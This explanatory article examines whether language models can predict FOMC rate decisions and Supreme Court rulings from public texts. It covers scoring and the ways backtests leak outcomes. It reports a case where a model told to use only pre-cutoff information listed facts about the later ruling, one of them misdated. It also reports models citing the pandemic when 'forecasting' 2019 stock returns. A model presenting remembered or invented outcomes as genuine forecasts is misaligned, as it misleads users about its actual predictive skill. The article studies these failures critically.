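# Can language models predict the decisions of central banks and courts from their public texts?

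## What do central banks and courts decide in private, and what do they publish?

A central bank manages a country's money, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate, which a committee chooses in most large economies. An appeals court reviews the rulings of lower courts, usually with several judges voting on each case. The committee and the court are both closed deliberative bodies, groups that discuss and vote in private and then announce a decision. A rate change moves the price of bonds, mortgages and currencies, and a ruling can settle the law for a whole country, so investors, lawyers and scholars have long tried to predict both. They work from the public record, which is everything the body and the parties before it have published by the time of the forecast. They don't have the private information, such as facts, views and bargains, that insiders know and have not yet published.

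Forecasters now often use language models to read the public texts of central banks and courts. The two bodies they study most are the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States, and the US Supreme Court. These bodies differ a good deal in what they publish and when.

### One meeting of the FOMC

According to the St. Louis Fed's *Introduction to the FOMC (Federal Open Market Committee)*, the FOMC's twelve voting members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and four of the other eleven regional bank presidents, who vote in rotation. The presidents who aren't voting that year also attend and speak, so nineteen people take part when every seat is filled.

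The meeting of January 27–28, 2026 is a convenient example, because it followed the practice of the preceding years. Some of that practice has since changed: the new chair, Kevin Warsh, cut the post-meeting statement and dropped its hints about future rates in June, as Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*, reported, and plans fewer rate-setting meetings from 2027, according to Gerlach (2026), in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*

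Much of the information used in a Federal Reserve meeting is public, including government figures on jobs, prices and output. About two weeks beforehand, the Federal Reserve also releases the Beige Book, a summary of what business contacts and others in each of its twelve districts have told its staff. Board economists present their own analysis in a private two-part report, the Tealbook. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, Part A contains the economic analysis and forecast, and Part B sets out policy options for the Federal Open Market Committee. The staff forecast circulates in the week before the meeting, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *A Day in the Life of the FOMC*. Under the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Rules and Authorizations* (2026), both parts are confidential, and at most of the regional banks only the president,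 the first vice president, seven other people and a few office staff may see Part B.

It seems doubtful that an outsider could predict the vote just by reading the Tealbook. Every member gets the same briefing materials, as the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) points out, and members still disagree, lately in public. An outsider lacks both the document and knowledge of how each member will weigh it.

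Between meetings, participants discuss the economy and their own views on interest rates in speeches and interviews, which help outsiders judge how they weigh the evidence. The Committee's rules allow this but bar participants from characterizing a colleague's views or predicting what the Committee will do. An outsider can therefore collect nineteen individual positions, some of them vague, but must combine them to estimate the Committee's decision without the participants' help.

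During the quiet period, or blackout, participants may not discuss the economy or monetary policy with the public. It runs from the second Saturday before a meeting to the end of the day after it. For this meeting, the Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods* lists January 17–29. Anyone forecasting on the morning of January 27 was therefore relying on official comments at least ten days old, plus newer economic data and market prices.

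The meeting is closed. A senior official of the New York bank reports on financial markets, and Board staff present their forecast. All the governors and presidents then give their views of the economy, in what insiders call a go-round. Next they discuss the policy options, and the members vote.

The Committee announces its decision in a short statement at 2 p.m. Eastern Time on the second day. The Chair holds a press conference half an hour later, according to Ryser's *Federal Reserve Sets 2027 FOMC Meeting Schedule*. A live forecast is one recorded before the body announces its decision, so the deadline for this meeting was 2 p.m. on January 28. At four meetings a year, though not in January, the Committee also releases a summary of the participants' economic projections without naming them.

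The Federal Reserve publishes the minutes of each meeting three weeks after the decision. They list who attended and how each member voted, and they summarize the arguments, mostly without names. A typical sentence begins "Two others emphasized". *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)* gives February 18 as the release date for the January minutes, a month before the March 17–18 meeting, so forecasters could use them to predict the March decision. Until December 2004, the Federal Reserve published each set of minutes about three days after the following meeting. A researcher who tests a model on 1998 decisions therefore has to withhold the previous meeting's minutes, because forecasters did not have them at the time.

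The full transcript, the agenda and the Tealbook come out after about five years, or around 2031 for this meeting. The delay is meant to let participants speak candidly, according to the Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* Other central banks that release transcripts wait longer: eight years at the Bank of England, ten at the Bank of Japan and twenty at the European Central Bank. For old meetings, researchers can compare what insiders knew with what outsiders could read.

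### One case at the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has nine justices, and most of its cases come from a federal court of appeals or a state's highest court. The lower court's ruling is public, so forecasters can try to predict what the justices will do with it. The justices' two main options are to affirm the ruling, which leaves it in force, or reverse it.

The losing party petitions the Court to hear the case. More than 7,000 petitions arrive each year, according to the U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*, and the justices accept a small fraction of them. Their law clerks, recent law graduates who assist them, write private memos recommending which to accept. Accepting a case takes four votes, so outsiders know that at least four justices voted to hear it, but usually not which ones.

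Both sides then file written arguments, called briefs. The party that lost in the lower court files first, the other side responds, and shorter replies follow. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, may also file a brief, as may outside groups with an interest in the result if they get permission. Anyone can read all of these documents, which is why the Supreme Court Historical Society calls the Court one of the most open government agencies. The Court has no close equivalent of the Tealbook, and it mostly keeps private only the justices' assessments of these public documents.

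The US Supreme Court hears oral argument in open court between October and April. Each side has about half an hour and spends most of it answering the justices' questions. Sessions now often run over because Chief Justice John Roberts tends to let the questions continue until his colleagues have no more, according to a University of Arkansas textbook. In most cases these questions are the justices' only public words about the dispute before they rule, so the argument transcript is an obvious input for a model.

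Within days of oral argument, the justices meet alone in conference. The public does not see this meeting, the vote taken there, or the drafts and changes of vote that follow. The Chief Justice speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority, without interruption. EBSCO's *Writing of Supreme Court opinions* describes a tentative vote, in the same order, to reverse or affirm the lower court's decision. If the Chief Justice is in the majority, he chooses which justice will write the Court's opinion; otherwise the most senior justice in the majority chooses. The author circulates drafts and revises them to keep the support of a majority, which must agree to the text. On rare occasions in close cases, a justice changes sides after reading the drafts, and what began as the dissent becomes the ruling.

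The opinion usually comes out by late June or early July. It gives the result and the reasons, and shows which justices joined and which dissented. Unanimous decisions tend to come sooner, so a case argued in October and still undecided in June has probably divided the Court, though the wait is only weak evidence. Nothing more is scheduled for release after the opinion, and the Court does not publish minutes or transcripts of its conferences.

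Forecasting the Supreme Court differs from forecasting the FOMC because of when each body votes. The FOMC votes and announces its decision on the same day, so a forecast made a week earlier is about a vote that hasn't happened yet, and a surprising inflation figure could still change the outcome. A forecast of a Supreme Court case made in the spring is often about a vote the justices took months earlier, so new events matter less and the task is mainly to infer an existing result.

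### What a language model does with these documents

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Further training lets it follow instructions, answer questions and summarize documents. Researchers use such models to study central banks and courts in three ways.

One way to use a language model is to have it label text. The researcher gives the model a sentence or a document and asks which category it belongs to, or how strongly it leans towards higher interest rates. The labels then go into an ordinary statistical forecast. Dunn, Meade and colleagues (2024), in *Using Generative AI Models to Understand FOMC Monetary Policy Discussions*, tested only the labelling step. They took about 5,100 sentences from FOMC minutes, sorted a fifth of them by hand into seven topics such as inflation and the labor market, and asked eleven models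 to do the same. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the correct labels it found. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.93. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 when the researchers gave it up to 100 sentences at a time instead of one sentence with its two neighbors. The models date from 2024, and the task is fairly easy by current standards. The result shows that models can sort the minutes about as an expert would, but the study did not test whether the sorted minutes help to predict the next decision.

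Researchers can also train a model on past decisions. They pair the documents from before each decision with what the body decided, and adjust the model until its predictions fit the outcomes. The model may learn patterns that no one thought to label. It may also learn quirks of a particular chair or set of justices, which can cause errors once the membership changes.

The most direct method is to give a general-purpose model the briefs in a case, or the latest statement and economic data, and ask for the probability that the Court will reverse or that the Committee will cut rates. The model needs no special training. For an old decision, however, its training data may already include the outcome, which is one reason that forecasts made before a decision are stronger evidence.

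### How to score a forecast

If a court reverses the lower court in 70% of its cases, which is close to the Supreme Court's real rate, a rule that always predicts "reverse" will have an accuracy (the share of outcomes predicted correctly) of 70% without using any text.

A baseline is a simple method that a model has to beat before its accuracy means much. For the FOMC, the usual baseline is to predict no change in rates. Studies of courts report case-level accuracy for the outcome and vote-level accuracy for individual judges' votes, and each needs its own baseline.

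Suppose a model reads the briefs and gives different cases different probabilities of reversal. In 60 of the cases it puts the chance of reversal at 90%, and the court reverses 54 of them. In the other 40 it puts the chance at 40%, and the court reverses 16. If any probability above 50% counts as a forecast of "reverse", the model is right 54 times in the first group and 24 times in the second, so its accuracy is 78%.

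Accuracy treats a forecast of 51% and one of 99% as the same. The Brier score does not. For each case, take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; the score is the average over all cases:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model in the example scores (54 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 16 × 0.36 + 24 × 0.16) / 100 = 0.15.

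| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "Reverse" with certainty, every time | 70% | 0.30 |
| 70% chance of reversal, every time | 70% | 0.21 |
| Model: 90% in 60 cases, 40% in 40 cases | 78% | 0.15 |
| Same model, but with 99% and 10% | 78% | 0.19 |

The top two rows are two versions of the same baseline. A model that scored 0.25 would do better than the version that is always certain but worse than the one that repeats the court's overall record, which is the fairer comparison.

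The model in the last row is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. Events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. The model in the third row is well calibrated, since its 90% cases end in reversal 90% of the time and its 40% cases 40% of the time. The overconfident version in the last row sorts the cases in the same way, but the cases it puts at 10% end in reversal 40% of the time, which worsens its Brier score. Calibration alone is not enough, because the baseline that gives every case 70% is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one case from another.

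Measuring forecast accuracy well takes many decisions. The FOMC has eight scheduled meetings a year, so five years of live forecasts would produce only 40 outcomes, and a handful of surprises could change the forecasters' ranking.

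## When does a test of a model measure real forecasting?

The FOMC meets only eight times a year, which is too few for most researchers, so they usually test their models on past decisions. In such a backtest, the researcher picks a date, called the information cutoff, and asks the model for a forecast using only what was public on that date. A backtest can cover hundreds of decisions in an afternoon, but it measures forecasting only if the model has no information from after the cutoff. Leakage is any route by which the outcome, or text written after it, reaches the model.

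A small leak of outcomes to the model can look like forecasting skill. Suppose a court reverses 70% of the time and a model has only learned to answer "reverse". If the outcome leaks in one case out of five, the model gets all of those right and 70% of the rest, so its accuracy is 76%. A reader would probably mistake the six extra points for a modest ability to predict rulings from briefs.

### Rulings as input

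Most courts publish little besides their rulings, so researchers who want to predict rulings from text often use the rulings themselves. A judgment usually sets out the facts, the parties' arguments, the court's reasons and the result. The researcher deletes the result, gives the model some or all of the rest, and asks who won. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) discusses a review of such research in which Medvedeva and McBride found that only 12 of 171 papers really predicted decisions. Much of the rest tested something easier, such as whether a program can recognize a result in text written to explain it.

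*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) used 584 judgments on whether states had violated any of three articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. The sample had equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would be right half the time. A standard classifier trained on counts of short word sequences in the judgments reached an average accuracy of 79%. The researchers had removed the section that announces the result. They stated that they used judgments as a stand-in for the applications and briefs, which they could not get.

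The Court's account of the facts was a poor stand-in for documents written before the ruling, because the Court writes it and may dwell on the facts that support its decision. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged this risk but thought it was limited, since the parties seldom dispute the facts by that stage. A clearer fault was found later. The training text still included passages in which the Court's arguments referred to the outcome. A corrected model, tested on nine articles, averaged 75% accuracy. The original 79% came from a different set of cases, so the four-point gap is only a rough guide to how much the leak raised accuracy.

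The Court also passes roughly 15–20% of applications on to the government concerned. When it does, it publishes a document with a summary of the applicant's account and its own questions to the government, often years before it rules. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), matched these early documents with the eventual judgments. They ran existing methods twice on the same cases, once with the facts as the judgment stated them and once with the early document. Forecasting from the early document was much harder.

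Part of that drop comes from closing the leak and part from having less information. The early document gives only the applicant's side, while the facts in a judgment also include the state's side and anything the Court's investigation found. The experiment can't separate the two effects, but the lower score is the relevant one for forecasting pending cases, whatever its cause.

Medvedeva and colleagues describe a similar case, an American study in which Branting and colleagues tried to predict whether a bar association would investigate a complaint against an attorney. From the complaint alone, the best of six systems reached an F1 score of 0.52. Adding other details known at the time, such as the attorney's history, raised the score to 0.55. Once the association's staff had coded the allegations, the score was 0.70. The staff's coding was legitimate information, but it came later and already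 contained somebody's opinion of the complaint.

Where early documents are unavailable, researchers can at least measure how much a model relies on giveaways. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) does this for the UK Employment Tribunal, which rules on disputes such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. The researchers used 13,253 judgments containing 33,158 claims. They had a language model write a short description of each claim, and they reused summaries of the facts from an earlier project, in which a model had been told to leave out the outcome. The task was to say from these two texts whether the claimant won, lost, or got some other result, such as an order to submit more evidence. A language model labelled the outcomes for training, but a human expert who had read the full judgments labelled the 1,128 test claims.

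Their most useful model was a simple one that counted how often each of 5,000 three-word phrases appeared. The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek, flag phrases that revealed the result, such as "claimant failed to", and it flagged 200 (4%). They then trained and tested the phrase-counting model with and without those phrases. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

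| Forecaster | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Employment-law PhD students, given the same summaries | about 51 |
| Model trained on the 200 flagged phrases only | 56.07 |
| Model trained on all phrases | 62.27 |
| The same model, with flagged phrases deleted from the test claims | 60.85 |
| Model trained again without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |

Predictions based on the 200 phrases alone beat the law students, which is a good reason to distrust an overall score on this kind of data. But a model that never saw those phrases scored less than one point lower than one that did. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments still contain useful signal after the shortcuts are removed, and that researchers can use them if they audit them first.

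This conclusion depends on the quality of the list of 200, which seems fairly rough. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each checked a sample of 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other on 73%, while DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like the ordinary name of a wage claim, which a claimant would use from the start of the case, so some of what the phrase-only model learned was probably legitimate. Conversely, the summaries derive from finished judgments, so the retrained model may still benefit from subtler traces of the outcome, such as which facts the judge thought worth mentioning.

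Researchers who can obtain the original filings avoid this problem. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) followed 102,721 civil lawsuits in state and federal courts across 12 US states, using 835,190 documents that the parties filed or the courts issued. They excluded the filing that recorded how each case ended and everything dated on or after it. A language model summarized each remaining document and answered a fixed set of questions about it. The researchers combined this information with the outcomes of the most similar earlier cases in a conventional statistical model, which estimated the probabilities of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement.

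The forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome in the test set. A version with only basic facts about the case, such as the area of law and the type of parties, was right 58% of the time, so the text, the similar cases, and the records of judges and law firms together added three percentage points. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right at least 95% of the time, but it gave such high probabilities for only about one document in twenty.

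The richer information improved accuracy by up to nine points in groups of easy and middling cases, but not in the most uncertain group. When Lera and colleagues compared cases of the same length, forecasts did not become more certain as filings accumulated. These are trial courts, and many of the cases ended in a bargain between the parties, so the 61% doesn't carry over to a panel of appeal judges. It is still one of the better indications of how well models can forecast from text written entirely before the outcome.

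### Outcomes in the training data

A test doesn't measure forecasting if the model has already read about the ruling, even if the test documents don't reveal it. A language model's training data includes news, court records and commentary up to some date, and an old decision may appear in it many times. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of the original GPT-4, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in September 2021. It solved most problems on the programming competition site Codeforces from before that date and failed on later ones. This sudden drop is strong evidence that the model had at least partly memorized the solutions. The absence of a drop is much weaker evidence against memorization, because developers may keep adding newer material after the stated date.

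Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, give an example from a court case. Joyce Hargress had appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, after the Social Security Administration refused her disability benefits. The researchers set the information cutoff at December 29, 2017, before the court ruled against her on February 27, 2018. They told the language model Qwen3.5-35B to use only information public before the cutoff, to list and date the facts behind its forecast, and to give the probability that she would win.

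The model put it at 0.00. All five facts on its list were about the court's decision, for instance that the court had affirmed the denial and rejected her arguments.

To see how much such facts matter, Zhang and colleagues ran the model again and again with different subsets of its own list. This gives each fact a weight φ, its Shapley value, which is the average change in the forecast when that fact joins the others, taken over every possible order. They then computed the share of the total weight that came from leaked facts:

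Leaked share = Σ |φ| × (1 if the fact became public after the cutoff, otherwise 0) / Σ |φ|

In the Hargress case each of the five facts had a weight of 0.2 and all five were leaked, so the share was 100%.

Next they added a checking step. It flagged all five facts, and the model had to produce a new list without them. The new facts were the legal standard for such appeals, the Eleventh Circuit's habit of deferring to the agency's judges, the agency judge's findings on her capacity for work, and the agency's refusal to look at the case again. The forecast moved to 0.15. A version that also checked dates by searching the web gave 0.15 as well.

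The leak-free forecast of 0.15 is about what a lawyer might have offered in December 2017. Its Brier score for this case is 0.0225, which is worse than the leaked forecast's score of 0, so a researcher who compared only the scores would prefer the leaky method.

The model dated the ruling January 11, 2018, more than six weeks too early. The date may reflect a garbled memory of the case, or the model may have invented a typical ruling. Either way, the model had no legitimate basis for certainty. The method counts any statement about a later event as leaked, whether true or made up.

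It is also unclear how much the model's memory of its training data affected the 0.15. The checking step removes facts from the written list but not from what the model learned in training, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A model could in principle recall the answer and then list acceptable reasons for it.

Their larger tests suggest that the damage from leaked facts depends on the subject. On 1,942 general forecasting questions that resolved before three models finished training, leaked facts carried 1.0% to 5.2% of the weight when the researchers only told the models to respect the cutoff. On 827 questions that resolved after training, where memory could not help, the share was 0.2% to 0.6%. For 100 US Supreme Court cases, the checking step cut the leaked share from 11.7% to 5.6%, but the Brier score barely changed, from 0.185 to 0.187. Zhang and colleagues infer that memory adds little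 when precedent and procedural history already suggest an answer. That may be right, but the same result would appear if remembered outcomes slipped past the check, and 100 cases is a small sample.

The result was different for stock prices. The researchers asked the model to rank groups of five stocks by their returns over the six months from December 1, 2019, on a scale where random ranking scores 0.5. With only the instruction to respect the cutoff, the model scored 0.704 and cited the pandemic and Moderna's vaccine among its reasons. With the check, it scored 0.602.

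The test on stock prices is probably the best guide to the FOMC of these tests. The Committee cut rates to near zero in two emergency moves in March 2020, which nobody would have forecast from the documents of December 2019. A model that has read about the pandemic can "forecast" the cuts easily. FOMC decisions are also far better known than Social Security appeals. Each one is a single number that thousands of articles repeat, so a general-purpose model has very likely seen all of the older ones in training, along with the inflation and unemployment figures that the Committee was waiting for. A model asked about a past meeting may therefore use economic data that nobody outside the government had at the time, even if it doesn't recall the vote.

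### Search results from after the cutoff

Many forecasting systems let the model search the web. In a backtest, researchers usually add a date filter meant to return only pages from before the cutoff. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this filter in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They searched Google for 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with the filter set to the day each question opened. They collected 38,879 pages and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, grade each from 0 (nothing relevant from after the cutoff) to 4 (the answer itself).

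For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak (a grade of 3 or 4), and for 41%, at least one gave the answer outright. These shares were higher with DuckDuckGo's filter, at 81% and 55%. The grades seem reliable enough for this purpose, because the model's grade matched the human grade on 76% of the 134 pages that people also graded, and most disagreements were between neighboring grades.

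The pages leak later information in several ways. Sites update old pages, so a database of missile tests first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. An old article may carry a sidebar of current headlines. Some pages state the wrong date. One gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also leak an answer by not listing an event. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war reveals that there was no war by 2024.

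Searches limited by date can reveal the answers to questions about both the FOMC and the Supreme Court. The Federal Reserve keeps its statements and minutes from 2021 onwards on a single calendar page and adds new links after every meeting. A search engine that dates the page by its first appearance would return it for a question about 2022, even though the page now links to the answer.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts, using 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's training data ended. With no search, the model's Brier score was 0.244, barely better than answering 50% every time. The score was 0.242 with only clean pages, which averaged 74 per question, and 0.108 with only the pages graded 3 or 4, about five per question.

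The gap is large, but it doesn't measure how much a typical backtest exaggerates. The researchers chose those 93 questions because each had at least one page that gave the answer, and they never gave the model the mix of clean and leaky pages that a real search returns. The same model also did both the grading and the forecasting, so it may have misread a page the same way both times. The audit still shows that the filter fails on most questions and that a mediocre forecaster can look excellent when the filter fails.

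Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a different way. On their 827 questions that resolved after training, the leaked share rose from below 1% to between 17% and 19% once the models could use date-filtered search. Search made forecasts somewhat more accurate on the older questions, but for all three models the leaked share grew much more than accuracy did.

Legal research tools can leak later information less visibly. A good way to find precedents is to search the sentences in which later rulings describe an earlier one, because those sentences often say what the earlier ruling stands for. Unless the search is limited by date, some of the sentences come from rulings issued after the case under study. *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* (Liu, Liu and Tan, 2026) measured this on European Court of Human Rights cases, where each ruling has an exact date. Searching these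 descriptions found many more of the relevant precedents than searching the rulings' own text, but 14.9% of the improvement came from citations not known to predate the case. The paper did not test outcome prediction, but a forecasting system that relied on a tool without date limits would receive a set of precedents that nobody could have assembled at the time, even if each precedent predated the case.

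### Training and test cases from the same period

Researchers usually test a model on a random selection of past decisions held back from training, so the model learns from cases decided both before and after the ones in the test. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, models of the European Court of Human Rights do worse when they are trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones, as in real forecasting. Over time, the interpretation of the law changes and new kinds of dispute come up.

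Randomly splitting decisions into training and test sets is especially misleading for interest rates, because rate decisions come in runs. In 2022 the FOMC raised rates at seven meetings in a row. Suppose a random split puts six of those in the training set and one in the test set. The documents of that year mention the war in Ukraine, so the model can learn that documents mentioning the war go with rate increases. It will then get the seventh right without having learned anything about how the Committee responds to inflation. That pattern would not have helped a forecaster in January 2022, before the war and the rate increases began.

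Related cases cause a similar problem. A single event may lead to several lawsuits, and one judgment may settle several claims. Watson and colleagues kept all claims from the same judgment on one side of the split, which is a sensible minimum. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster trained on who won an election has learned something about who won the primaries. Similarly, a model trained on the June rate decision has a strong hint about the May decision.

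### Cleaner tests and what they miss

The obvious way to avoid mixing periods is to train on earlier decisions and test on later ones. Lera and colleagues trained on the 80% of cases that began earliest and tested on the rest. For comparison, they used only similar cases that had ended before the new case began. The best-known statistical model of the US Supreme Court was also tested on decisions later than those it was trained on.

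Even with this careful design, the training set can include outcomes from a time when some of the test cases were already under way, because a lawsuit filed just before the dividing line may end years after it. The effect is probably small with so many cases, but a careless dividing line could matter a good deal in a sample of 40 FOMC meetings.

A time-ordered split also doesn't keep later text out of a general-purpose language model's training data. Some researchers have therefore trained language models from scratch on text that stops at a given date. This prevents the model from memorizing later outcomes, but it requires a new model for each cutoff, and only the companies that build the strongest commercial models can do it for those models.

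For tests that let a model search the web, El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen document sets, which are copies of web pages saved before the outcome was known. Saved pages can't pick up later edits, but the choice of pages can still hint at what happened. FutureSearch's system, for example, stores old pages but ranks them with today's Google, which reflects what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, they got prominent pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. They suggest using simple keyword search or older ranking software instead, though the search results would probably be worse. Frozen documents also don't remove what the model remembers from its training.

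Testing only on outcomes from after a model's training prevents it from recalling the answers, provided the stated training cutoff is right. Developers publish cutoff dates as guidance and don't guarantee them. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden had met President Xi that year. At first it identified no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They note that this could have been a guess, since the press had discussed the visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, except that companies sometimes add recent facts to the standing instructions their chatbots receive. A buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff would exclude most of this later information.

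Testing only on decisions made after a model's release leaves a small sample. In the first six months, the FOMC holds about four scheduled meetings and the Supreme Court decides only a few dozen cases. By then, the developer may have released a newer model.

In any test on finished decisions, even recent ones, a forecaster can sometimes infer the answer from knowing that the question has already been settled. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster tested on it in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the question could only have been settled already if she had died. The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had been settled early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another.

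Tests on court cases can have the same problem. Unanimous rulings tend to come sooner, so a test set of Supreme Court cases argued in the autumn and decided by January would contain unusually many easy ones. A model could do well on it and then do worse on cases decided in June. Researchers can avoid this by including a case only if its result would be known by the time of the test, whatever that result was. One way is to wait until the end of the Court's term and use all the cases argued in it.

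Paleka and colleagues judge all other tests against live forecasts. An outcome that nobody has announced cannot leak through training data, an updated page or a badly drawn split between training and test data. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a public website that makes live forecasts for the European Court of Human Rights. It reads the early documents in pending cases, publishes a forecast, and later shows the ruling beside it. Earlier work with the system reported an accuracy of around 70%.

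Live testing is slow, and it corrects flaws in the test but not gaps in the model's input. JURI SAYS, for example, still uses only the early document. COHUBICOL, a European research project on law and computing, warns that the system's forecasts rest on a partial account of what the judges considered. Live forecasts may also draw on published human forecasts or market prices, which is legitimate if the goal is the best forecast but obscures what the model adds.

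Luck is harder to rule out, especially for central banks. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who guesses the winner of the 2024 presidential election and bases every other political forecast for 2025 on that guess. Half the time, the guess will be right and the forecaster will look skilled on dozens of questions. Likewise, if a model assumes at the start of the year that the FOMC will keep cutting, its forecasts of the next eight decisions are closer to one test than to eight. Even five years of live forecasts might include only three or four changes of direction, and those are what a forecaster most needs to get right.

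## Does the wording of central bank texts predict the next rate decision?

Few researchers have tried to forecast rate decisions before they are made. Most instead give each central bank text a stance score, which measures how far it leans towards higher interest rates (hawkish) or lower ones (dovish), and then compare the scores with what the bank did.

Papers on stance scores tend to blur three claims: that a model can label the tone of a text as an expert would, that tone correlates with later interest rates, and that tone can predict a committee's decision at a particular meeting before it meets. Many studies support the first claim and a fair number support the second, but hardly any test the third.

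### Turning a sentence into a score

According to the minutes of the FOMC's March 2018 meeting, "growth rates of household spending and business fixed investment had moderated" from a strong fourth quarter. Kim, Spörer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Small Really Beautiful for Central Bank Communication?*, had five programs and human labelers rate the sentiment of this sentence, meaning whether the news about growth was good or bad. Bad news about growth usually points towards lower rates, so "negative" roughly means dovish.

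Word lists are the oldest method. VADER, a general list made for social media posts, adds up the scores of positive and negative words. Lists made for central banks pair a subject with a direction. *Trillion Dollar Words* (Shah, Paturi and Chava, 2023) tested one in which "inflation" with "rising" makes a sentence hawkish, "unemployment" with "rising" makes it dovish, and a negation such as "did not" reverses the label.

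A topic model finds groups of words that tend to appear together and describes each sentence by the groups its words come from. This requires no labeled text. It identifies the subject of a sentence but not whether the sentence points to higher or lower rates.

To train a classifier, people label a sample of sentences, and a small language model learns to reproduce their labels. Kim and colleagues used FinBERT, which had been trained on labelled financial text, and a version trained further on 1,375 FOMC sentences. They also prompted two large models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, with eight labelled examples followed by the sentence to classify.

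| Method | Result for the March 2018 sentence |
|---|---|
| General word list (VADER) | Positive |
| Central bank word list | Dovish |
| Topic model | Probably "economic growth", with no direction |
| Classifier (FinBERT, both versions) | Negative |
| Prompted model (GPT-4) | Neutral |
| Prompted model (Llama 3) | Negative |
| Human annotators | Neutral |

The annotators labeled the sentence neutral because growth was slowing from a high level, and Kim and colleagues call it one of the most debatable in their set. The central bank list labels it dovish because it contains "growth" and "strong", and the list treats "growth" like "unemployment". The list would therefore also label a plain report of strong growth dovish, though most economists would call it hawkish. Even a perfect label wouldn't have helped a forecaster much, since the Committee raised rates at that same meeting.

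A document's score combines the labels of its sentences. Shah and colleagues use the simplest formula:

Score = (hawkish sentences − dovish sentences) / all sentences counted

*The Fed's Fine-Tune* (Byun, Fees and colleagues, 2026) works with paragraphs and leaves the neutral ones out of the score. *Reading Copom's Tone* (Santos, 2026) multiplies each count by the average strength, from 0 to 1, that a language model gave to the document's hawkish or dovish phrases.

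The score depends heavily on the formula. Santos studied Copom, the committee that sets rates at Brazil's central bank. Its statement of August 5, 2026 had eight hawkish sentences, two dovish and nine neutral. Santos's formula gives +0.23. Subtracting dovish from hawkish sentences and dividing by the total gives +0.32, or +0.60 if neutral sentences are left out. If they are left out, a text with one hawkish sentence and the rest neutral would score +1.00, the most hawkish score possible.

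### How well models label tone

*Trillion Dollar Words* is the usual reference for labelled data. Shah and colleagues sampled 2,379 sentences from FOMC minutes, speeches and press conferences published between 1996 and 2022. Two annotators labelled each sentence as hawkish, dovish or neutral, following a written guide, and agreed about 91% of the time. Against these labels, the central bank word list reached an F1 score of 0.50, the May 2023 version of ChatGPT reached 0.59 without being given any examples, and the best trained classifier reached 0.72.

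Later work is larger in scale than the dataset. In a March 2026 presentation from the International Monetary Fund, Gregarek describes a classifier trained on 1,200 labelled sentences in several languages. The Fund has applied it to more than 25 million sentences from 78,000 documents. *Op-Fed* (2025) adds labelled sentences from FOMC transcripts.

Prompted models have also nearly or fully caught up with the trained classifiers. In November 2026, *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (Liu, Huang and Yang, 2026) tested two inexpensive models that return a probability for each possible answer. Without any labelled examples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna matched 66% of the Trillion Dollar Words labels and a rival model, Jev, matched 73%. These figures are accuracies, not F1 scores, so they are only roughly comparable with the 2023 results, but the best trained classifier from that year would still be competitive.

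Shah and colleagues mixed sentences from all years in training and testing. They also trained a version on 1996–2019 and tested it on 2020–2022, and the score held at 0.71. In *LabelFusion-TS*, Schlee, Lukassen and Weisser (2026) ran a harder test, training only on sentences up to September 2015 and testing on 418 later ones. A prompted model scored 64.1 out of 100, a trained classifier 66.1, and a system that combined both with recent data on interest rates, inflation and unemployment scored 70.2.

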